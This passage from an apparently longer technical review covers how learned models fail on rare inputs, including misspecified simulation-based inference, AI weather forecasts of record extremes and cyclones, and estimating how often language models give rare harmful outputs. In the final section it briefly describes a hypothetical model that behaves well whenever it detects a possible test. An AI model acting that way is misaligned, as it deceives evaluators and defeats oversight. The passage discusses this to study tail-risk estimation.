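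Misspecification affects MCMC and neural networks differently. Suppose a parameter has a standard normal prior, the noise has variance 1, and a broken sensor gives a reading of 20. The posterior then has mean 10 and variance 0.5. This is a poor conclusion to draw from a broken sensor, but it is correct under the assumed model, which doesn't include broken sensors, and MCMC would return it. At each step, MCMC calculates p(20|θ) × p(θ) for a proposed value of θ and compares the result with that for the current value. This calculation is the same however rare readings of 20 are.

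A network does not use such a formula. Nearly all its training readings lay between −4 and 4, so its output at 20 depends on how its layers extrapolate. It might give a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.01. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that this output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model. The scientist then has an assumed model that misdescribes the world and a network that fails to reproduce that model's posterior. MCMC removes only the network's error.

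Schmitt and colleagues measured that error in a model of how quickly people make two-way decisions. In the model, which has five unknown parameters, evidence drifts randomly until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. They trained an NPE network on clean simulations, then replaced 10% of the reaction times in the test data with very fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture of both. For 100 datasets of each kind, they compared 4,000 samples from the network with 4,000 from MCMC. Both methods assumed the clean model, so differences between their results come from the network and not from the contamination itself.

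The table gives the median distance between the two sets of samples, measured by *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The last column gives a warning score, explained below.

| Test data | Distance between network and MCMC | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
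| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

When fast guesses made up 10% of the reaction times and the rest came from the assumed model, the network's error was more than ten times as large as on clean data. Schmitt and colleagues add that posteriors from misspecified models may still look legitimate, so a scientist can't rely on spotting the problem in the output.

### Scores that flag unfamiliar data

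The warning score is calculated from the summary instead of the posterior. During training, an extra loss pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution. The score is the MMD between the summaries of the real data and the simulated ones. Schmitt and colleagues set the warning threshold so that correctly simulated data would exceed it 5% of the time. In the reaction-time experiment, the score ranked the four conditions in the same order as the network's error.

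In another experiment, the score gave a much weaker warning for extreme versions of familiar digits than for a new digit that caused less error. A network learned to infer 20 style variables, such as slant, from simulated images of the digits 0 to 4. It was given each digit's label, and the usual spread of styles was halved. On familiar images, the typical error was 0.124 and the score was 0.026. On the same digits in more extreme styles, the error rose to 0.896 but the score only to 0.165. On the digit 9, which was not in the training data, the error was 0.693 and the score was 2.470.

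The result also depends on what the summary preserves. In a simple problem with two unknown means, a summary of four numbers revealed that the noise in the data had changed, but a summary of two did not. The longer summary also made the posterior more sensitive to the change, which led to larger errors, while the change had little effect on the posterior from the shorter summary.

Misspecification is harder to detect from one dataset than from several. Schmitt and colleagues simulated COVID-19 outbreaks from three altered versions of an epidemic model. Given one outbreak, the test detected the version without public interventions 99.8% of the time and the version without a stage for infected carriers 63% of the time. Given five outbreaks, it detected all three versions almost every time. Germany's real case counts from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded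 that the model was well specified for that period. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because the German data cover only one outbreak, and the test misses 37% of single outbreaks simulated without the carrier stage.

### Training on real data without knowing the parameters

Other repairs try to make the network accurate on unfamiliar data. *Self-consistency losses* do this with a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

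p(x) = p(x|θ) × p(θ) / p(θ|x).

The left side does not depend on θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. If the right side varies with θ when the network's q(θ|x) replaces the posterior, q is wrong.

For example, the reviewer from the first section has to decide whether a command archives old hospital records or deletes live ones. Suppose that each has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the logs have probability 0.18 if the command archives and 0.02 if it deletes. The correct posterior is 0.9 for archiving and 0.1 for deletion, which makes the right side 0.1 for both hypotheses. If a network gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the right side is 0.09 for archiving and 1 for deletion. Because these values differ, the reviewer can tell that the network's posterior is wrong without knowing what the command really does.

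Mishra and colleagues add a penalty for this mismatch to the usual NPE loss, and calculate it on real data without known parameters:

penalty = Var_θ [ ln p(x|θ) + ln p(θ) − ln q(θ|x) ].

They prove that, if the likelihood is known, only the assumed model's posterior minimizes the penalty, wherever the data come from. In the ten-parameter problem, they used 32 unlabelled datasets with values centred on 3. The network was then almost exact where NPE had collapsed, and it stayed accurate on data far from both the simulated and unlabelled training examples.

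The proof does not hold when researchers also have to learn the likelihood. A network that always returns the prior, paired with a learned likelihood that is the same for every parameter value, has no mismatch but is useless. Mishra and colleagues still saw considerable improvements in their tests with a learned likelihood.

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found less consistent results. They estimated p(x) for a model with 20 unknown means. With a known likelihood and unlabelled data centred on 5, the estimates were nearly perfect at 5 and had a small error at 8. With a learned likelihood, the self-consistency penalty helped only sometimes.

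They also trained a classifier to output the probabilities of two competing models directly from the data. On shifted data, the classifier was inaccurate with or without the penalty, and methods that first estimated the parameters did much better. Of the methods they compared, the classifier is the most similar to a harm estimator trained on labelled examples, since both map an input directly to a probability.

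*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner, 2026) shows that when real data arrive in batches, updating the network on each new batch can make it lose accuracy on earlier ones. Keeping a small store of old data for retraining greatly reduced this problem, as did penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier batches.

### Learning the simulator's error

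Self-consistency training targets the posterior of the assumed model, even when that model is wrong. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) changes the model instead. It treats each real observation as a simulated one plus an unknown, normally distributed error whose spread may depend on the parameters. First, a network learns the simulator's likelihood. Then the error distribution and the posterior network train together on real data with unknown parameters. Finally, the posterior network trains on simulated data with the learned error added.

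They tested the method on four problems, using 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations from the altered process, and measured coverage on 1,000 new observations. The table shows actual minus stated coverage, averaged over many levels. Negative numbers mean overconfidence. If the levels are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, regions that never contained the true parameters would score −0.5.

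| Problem and what the simulator gets wrong | NPE | Self-consistency, learned likelihood | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth: cells missing from the core | −0.44 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic: weekend cases reported late | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum: 20% noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Star spectra: stars from an unusual population | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

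NPE was severely overconfident on the first three problems, including the epidemic, where the simulator's only flaw was that it didn't move 5% of weekend cases to Mondays. A fixed error model worked when its assumptions suited the problem. The learned error model had close to zero calibration error on three problems and was underconfident on the pendulum.

The poor results for self-consistency don't contradict those of Mishra and colleagues. Here the method had only a learned likelihood, and even the exact posterior of a wrong model can be overconfident about the true parameters.

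The star problem comes closest to testing rare inputs. The simulator's physics was correct, but the stars came from a stream poor in heavy elements, and such stars are uncommon under the prior, which covers the whole galaxy. NPE therefore trained on few similar stars. Its overconfidence may also come partly from the prior itself, which would skew an exact calculation too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity.

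The method is limited mainly by the form of error that researchers choose. If that form can't describe the real discrepancy, the posterior can still be wrong. Coverage was also poor with very few real observations, and the method was slightly underconfident when the simulator was right. The training loss is a sum over all real observations, so an error that affects one in 10,000 would have little influence on the learned distribution.

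### Falling back to slower sampling

The workflow by Li and colleagues, introduced in the first section, uses importance sampling and then, if necessary, MCMC for datasets that fail its test for unfamiliar data. They applied it to four problems. The first imitated unfamiliar data by simulating from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. The second used data from the training simulator, and the last two used data from real experiments.

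| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from the network | Accepted after importance sampling | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Minutes, against MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 against 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 against 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 against 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 against 11,594 |

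The workflow was much faster than MCMC on every problem, and importance sampling corrected most of the rejected posteriors. In the human decision-making problem, the 675 datasets that reached MCMC were 4.5% of the total but took 80% of the running time. For the unresolved datasets, Li and colleagues recommend running MCMC for longer or revising the model.

They also compared the network's posteriors with reference samples from a carefully tuned MCMC run. On three problems, the posteriors that the test rejected were markedly worse than those it accepted. On the problem with yes-or-no outcomes, however, the rejected datasets were just the most unusual 5% or so of ordinary simulated data. The network's posteriors for these appeared good, although the importance weights were unreliable for 56 of the 481. Moderately rare inputs therefore did little harm here, but on the ten-parameter problem the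 network failed badly on data at about the 97th percentile of distance.

The accepted posteriors were somewhat less accurate than those from the slower methods, and no later stage checks them. When errors have serious consequences, Li and colleagues suggest sending every dataset through importance sampling and then, where necessary, through MCMC. Both stages need a likelihood that the researcher can calculate, which many simulators lack. Both also return the posterior of the assumed model even when that model is wrong.

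## AI weather forecasts of tropical cyclones and record-breaking extremes

Most of the tests so far evaluated a network against simulated data or the posterior of an assumed model. Weather forecasting allows a more independent test, because a trained network and a physical simulation can forecast the same storm, and both forecasts can be checked against instrument measurements within days.

A conventional weather forecast is a form of per-input inference. For each forecast, a computer starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations for wind, heat and moisture step by step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has the leading system, which includes a single high-resolution run (HRES) and an *ensemble* (IFS-ENS) of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of the 50 runs take a city above 40°C, the forecast probability is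 30%.

A learned weather model replaces the physical equations with a neural network. Its developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to days or weeks. A *deterministic* model gives one forecast, while a *probabilistic* model gives a different sample each time it runs, so forecasters can build an ensemble from it.

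### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested FourCastNet, a deterministic learned model, on storms stronger than any in its training data. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data.

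The pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data by deleting every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including storms of roughly Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control set, they deleted the same number of snapshots at random but kept all the strong storms. For two more sets, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

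They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The networks trained on the full data or the control set followed the storms' growth fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted it would weaken.

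These errors are false negatives, in which the forecast shows a moderate storm instead of a devastating one, with no indication of a problem. Ordinary scores did not reveal the failure either, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. The control networks did well with equally little data, so the cause must be the missing storms and not the smaller training set.

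The networks trained without the strong storms of just one basin did much better on that basin. Many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as those trained on everything. All the training sets also contained many cyclones outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Such cyclones draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical ones draw it from condensing moisture. A network can apparently reuse what it learned from similar storms elsewhere, but not from a different kind of storm with equally low pressure.

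In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km across, while the wettest 12 hours there in the training data had 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. They attribute the successes to the many similar storms in the training data that brought as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. But they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, so the evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

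When a network is trained on data from the whole globe, a local record may therefore resemble training examples from other places. This makes rare inputs harder to distinguish from out-of-distribution ones, because whether an input is new depends on which earlier cases count as similar.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence of failure on real extremes. It defines a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extremes in ERA5 for the same land location and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. About one in 1,100 of the tested combinations of place and time was a heat record, although neighbouring places often broke records in the same heatwave.

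Over the whole year, the deterministic learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than the learned models at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

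The learned models mostly underestimated how extreme the records were. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too calm for wind records. They also predicted too few records. The error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They argue that physical equations have no such cap, so HRES can forecast values that nobody has observed.

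The learned models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. If several of them forecast a mild day, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right.

### Why the best average forecast can miss records

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is unfair. Developers train deterministic AI models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES instead forecasts one physically possible outcome. A mean is less extreme than many of the outcomes it averages, so it tends to fall short of records even if the network has learned the right distribution.

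For example, suppose the temperature x in the physical run and the actual temperature y are measured in standard deviations from average, and are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.9. Given x, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.9x.

| | Physical run, x | Forecast with least squared error, 0.9x |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on all days | 0.20 | 0.19 |
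| Average forecast when y = 4 | 3.60 | 3.24 |
| Mean squared error when y = 4 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The second forecast is better on average but has twice the squared error on the extreme days. Both contain the same information, since a user could recover the first by dividing the second by 0.9. The second forecast's shortfall is 0.19y, which grows linearly as the weather becomes more extreme, so the linear growth that Zhang and colleagues observed does not by itself show that the models failed to extrapolate. A hard cap on the forecasts would make the shortfall grow by one degree for every extra degree of heat.

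*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that training on squared error smooths forecasts. It compared models from weather centres around the world. After ten days, every learned model had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km. The China Meteorological Administration's model achieved the lowest temperature error of any learned model beyond day seven by suppressing features it could not predict, starting at scales of about 8,000 km.

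However, smoothing does not explain all of Zhang and colleagues' results. Selecting cases by the observed outcome favours forecasts that exaggerate, which is called the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid this, they also selected cases in which the forecasts of both HRES and a version of GraphCast exceeded the record, and HRES was still more accurate. In the example above, 0.9x would score best on this test, because it has the smallest expected squared error for any given x. This set of cases was much smaller, but the result suggests that the deterministic models had a real weakness on records as well as a smoother output.

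### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same historical data. According to Physics World, the team is now testing some of these models. Wessel and colleagues have already tested some for heat.

Testing a distribution requires a score that takes all of it into account. The usual one in weather forecasting is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

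CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ × E|X − X′|,

where y is the observed value and X and X′ are independent samples from the forecast. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the variable. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For a single forecast with no spread, the CRPS is just the absolute error. If the temperature reaches 41°C, a flat forecast of 38°C scores 3. A forecast that gives equal chances to 36°C and 40°C has the same mean but scores 3 − 1 = 2. In expectation, no forecast scores better than the true distribution, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or smoothing.

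Wessel and colleagues tested two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, on land temperatures in 2022. The operational versions are called WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They compared the models with IFS-ENS, both raw and after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. For yes-or-no events such as a new record, they used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The first three columns below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from half a day to five days. They defined records much as Zhang and colleagues did, but for each hour as well as each month.

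| Forecast | Brier score improvement over raw IFS-ENS, hottest 10% of past values | Same, for records | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 23% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 16% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Corrected IFS-ENS | 11% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Raw IFS-ENS | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The learned models kept or extended their advantage as the threshold rose, and their probabilities for records were close to the observed frequencies. The raw physical ensemble predicted far too few records, while the corrected ensemble missed few records but predicted too many. These results contradict a general claim that learned forecasts are worst in the tail.

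The comparison with IFS-ENS depends partly on the reference data. The main results use ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, on which DeepMind had fine-tuned both FGN and GenCast. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational data 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned models had worse Brier scores for records than IFS-ENS at three days but better ones at three and a half. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, FGN's score for records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at three days and 19% better at three and a half, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. But half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS.

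Wessel and colleagues note that their study does not rule out poor forecasts beyond the training distribution. It covers one year and one smoothly varying quantity, and a record July temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data may already contain similar values. The experiment with deleted cyclones therefore remains the clearest test of how models forecast events with no close counterpart anywhere in the training data.

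### Large gains near cyclones, with winds that are too weak

Cyclones are a harder test for probabilistic models because forecasters need to know both where a storm will go and how strong it will be. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they compared IFS-ENS with versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 (a probabilistic successor to FourCastNet) trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they compared IFS-ENS with FGN and the operational GenCast.

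To score the tracks, they smoothed each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability density and took the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's actual position. They kept only storms with enough predicted tracks from every model, which left 106 storms in the first group and 41 in the second.

| Storms | Learned model | Share of storms on which it beat IFS-ENS | Its average score | IFS-ENS average score |
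|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 13.39 | 13.49 |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 13.31 | 13.49 |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78% | 12.55 | 13.06 |
| 2025 | FGN | about 90% | 12.13 | 13.06 |

Lower scores are better. The difference of 0.93 between FGN and IFS-ENS means FGN typically gave about 2.5 times as much probability density to the storm's actual location. The two groups contain different storms and different versions of IFS-ENS, so the better results for 2025 do not show how much fine-tuning helped.

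Chalumeau and colleagues also calculated the CRPS for wind and pressure over the whole globe and in boxes around the cyclone tracks. Both operational learned models improved on IFS-ENS by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid in global climate simulations, so this is direct evidence that a learned model can improve most in a rare region. But cyclone regions are still thousands of times more common than the one-in-a-million example in the first section, and four decades of training data contain many cyclones.

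Yet both models underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. The two models' ensembles also had too little spread. The true wind fell outside the range of the members too often, especially above it. IFS-ENS had too much spread at those lead times.

A forecast can have a good CRPS and still be biased about the strongest wind, because the CRPS is averaged over every point in the box and the strongest wind occurs at only one of them. Position errors can also worsen the score more than intensity errors. Suppose the wind is 10 m/s everywhere except at one grid point, where it is 40 m/s. A forecast that puts a peak of 32 m/s at the right point has a total error of 8. A forecast that puts a peak of 40 m/s at the next point has a total error of 60, because it is 30 too low at the first point and 30 too high at the second. The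 forecast with the weaker peak scores far better, although it would be the worse basis for deciding how strong a sea wall should be.

The training data also contribute to the bias. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the winds in the learned forecasts remained closer to ERA5 than to the operational data used for fine-tuning. A model can therefore match its training data well and still understate the danger. The models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure much better. After Chalumeau and colleagues removed differences in overall strength, the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. The models seem to have learned how storms are organized but to underestimate their strength.

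A cyclone's location is usually the easier part to forecast, because the large-scale winds that steer it are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues also point to another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US physical ensemble scored better on tracks than the learned ensembles. Their own study starts from storms that occurred, so it does not count false alarms.

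### Training on the rare cases themselves

Better data reduces the bias in cyclone strength. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a version of FGN on global weather data and expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The cyclone records take up only about 10 megabytes, while the weather data takes up 20 terabytes. At many lead times, the resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, had less than half the CRPS for storm strength of either IFS-ENS or a version of GenCast whose wind speeds the team had corrected. Its average error was also lower than that of a specialized US regional model with a far finer grid.

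Adding physical simulations to the learned model still helped. The errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were fairly weakly correlated with those of the physical models, and a weighted average of the new model and an existing consensus of forecasts beat the consensus by an average of 28% for tracks and 6% for strength. Methods that fail on different storms can correct each other's errors, unlike several networks trained on the same data.

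Learned models are also fast enough to run larger ensembles, which can represent smaller probabilities. If preparing costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, a city that wants to minimize its expected costs should prepare at any probability above 0.1%. The smallest nonzero probability that an ensemble of 50 can represent is 2%. An outcome with a true probability of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 samples and a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000. Alet and colleagues found that, at this ratio of cost to loss, 1,000 members gave more useful warnings seven days ahead than 50 members gave five days ahead.

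Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the model's distribution. WeatherNext Cyclones was still slightly overconfident about the strongest winds.

### Using a learned model to steer a physical simulation

A learned model that is wrong about the probability of an extreme can still help to calculate it. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined the two kinds of model in a form of importance sampling. They wanted the probability of extreme week-long heatwaves in PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model, and trained a network to imitate PlaSim on 100 simulated years. Their method then works as follows:

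1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
2. At set times, use the network to forecast how hot each simulation will be in early August.
3. Copy the simulations that are heading towards a heatwave, with small changes so that the copies diverge, and stop some of the others.
4. Adjust the weights to compensate. If one simulation becomes four, for example, each copy counts for a quarter.
5. Add up the weights of the simulations that end in a heatwave, and divide by the total.

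The network determines only where computing time is used. PlaSim simulates every heatwave, and the weights correct for the selection. A poor network therefore makes the estimate noisier but in principle does not bias it.

PlaSim needs little enough computing that the answer could be checked against 50,000 direct simulations. The combined method was accurate for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 direct simulations were reliable only up to about one in 50 years. Sampling the network directly 50,000 times gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that happen every decade or so. For once-in-10,000-year events, the combined method usually needed about a hundredth of the computing of direct simulation. By one measure the saving was smaller for France, where variance fell by a factor of at most 25, and by a factor of 10 for the rarest events.

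The guide has to be reasonably good. When Lancelin and colleagues replaced the network with a traditional rule that favours simulations that are already hot, the estimated severity of heatwaves levelled off for events rarer than about one in 100 years, which wrongly suggested an upper limit. The rule had missed the ways a cool July can turn into an extreme August, and no sign of them appeared in the limited sample.

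Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for extremes more directly. They use gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that would have made a past storm far worse. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but with one such change, the simulated storm struck the US East Coast much as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This search can find dangerous cases that random sampling would almost never produce, but it does not estimate their probability. It also relies on the weather model being accurate for storms that nobody has observed. Lancelin and colleagues could check their results against direct simulation, but only in PlaSim, and the real frequency of such heatwaves may differ.

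## Estimating how often a language model gives a rare harmful output

A language model writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If asked the same question 10,000 times, the model can therefore refuse 9,999 times and give harmful instructions once.

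Methods for measuring how often a language model gives a rare harmful output run new computation for each question. The amount they use indicates how much computation a developer would need to check a fast harm estimator independently.

### Plain sampling and the 3/n rule

The simplest check is to sample n replies and count the harmful ones. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that all n replies are harmless is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so n harmless replies rule out any rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

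If a model gives no harmful replies in a hundred trials, its rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million trials with no harmful replies. If one reply is harmful, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and the developer needs 4.7 million trials. Rates this low still matter, because a model that answers a million questions a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm gives one harmful reply a day on average.

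The bound applies only to the questions for which the developer sampled replies. Three million harmless replies to one question do not bound the rate of harmful replies to another, or even to the same question in different words.

### Low probability estimation in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem, which they call *low probability estimation*. Given a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output, the task is to estimate

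P = Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D,

when P is too small for plain sampling. They point out that a sample with no hits can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Their experiments used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. Each input was a string of a few dozen tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model producing a particular target token next. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and ran each one on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to get reference probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution whose probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

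Two of the methods used importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that make the target token likely and reweighting them. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other swapped one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that together make the target token likely.

The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal activations (the numbers the last layer uses to calculate its output) on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the target. It does not need to find an input that produces the target. The better of the two versions splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

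For example, suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is that large for one input in 1,000. About 66 of the samples will have a large first part and about 66 a large second part, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 66 × 66 hits in 4.3 billion pairs, or about one in a million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but if they are always large together, the true probability is one in 1,000.

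The two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by the pairing method and then a simple bell-curve extrapolation, which did barely better than giving the same constant for every token. The version that treats tokens separately did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

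Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this argument to a model that behaves well whenever it detects a possible test. Testers might never find an input on which such a model fails, but analyzing its internal structure might reveal the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. The probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, if the features are independent, but one in 100 if they always activate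 together. When the center published this work in 2024, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found the opposite ranking, with importance sampling last. Much of the difference probably comes from how they scored the estimates.

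For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This measure of error depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. But it is infinite when the estimate q is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. So before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. The curve replaces zeros with a small positive number and can also correct a method whose estimates are consistently too high. A developer who doesn't know the true probabilities could not make this adjustment.

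Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates instead. They also fixed a bug in the published code for the pairing method, which improved its results. Their scoring rule is

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The parameter α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and the penalties for a tenfold error are as follows.

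| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | 100 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest values of α between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks, where a tester would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger. The rule is *proper* for every α, as the CRPS for weather forecasts is, so a tester who knew the true probability would gain nothing by exaggerating it.

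They also introduced an estimator based on *splitting*, similar to the method Lancelin and colleagues used for heatwaves. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, and copies these until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies by random steps, without letting any fall below the cutoff for that 40%, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so the estimate reaches one in a billion after about 23 rounds.

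The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions. Lower is better, and the importance sampling column gives the better of the two versions in each row.

| Model | α | Importance sampling | Pairing | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.5 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers | 1.5 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers | 1.5 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| One layer | 2 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
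| Two layers | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 2 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

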